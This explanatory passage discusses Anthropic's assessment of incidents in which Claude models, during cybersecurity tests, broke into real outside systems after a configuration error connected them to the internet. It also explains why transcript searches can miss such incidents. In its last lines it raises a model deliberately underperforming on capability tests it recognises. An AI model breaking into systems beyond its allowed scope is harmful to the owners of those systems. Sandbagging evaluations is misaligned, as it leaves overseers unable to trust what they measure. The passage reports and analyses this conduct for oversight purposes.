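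A search of transcripts can undercount incidents if it leaves some transcripts out, as happened at Anthropic. During some cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real outside systems because a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the missing transcripts in August while preparing material for METR.

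Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. It is much stronger evidence than the first search, but the share of incidents the scan catches is still uncertain. Even if the four were a random sample, a scan that misses about half of all incidents could still have found them all. All four happened in tests built by the same partner, so they were not a random sample, and the scan might do worse on a different kind of incident.

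The reviewers' main reason for agreeing with Anthropic depends less on such searches. A model that lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe also lacks it in situations nobody has logged. But developers must establish this limit again for each more capable model, and a model that recognises a capability test might deliberately do badly on it.
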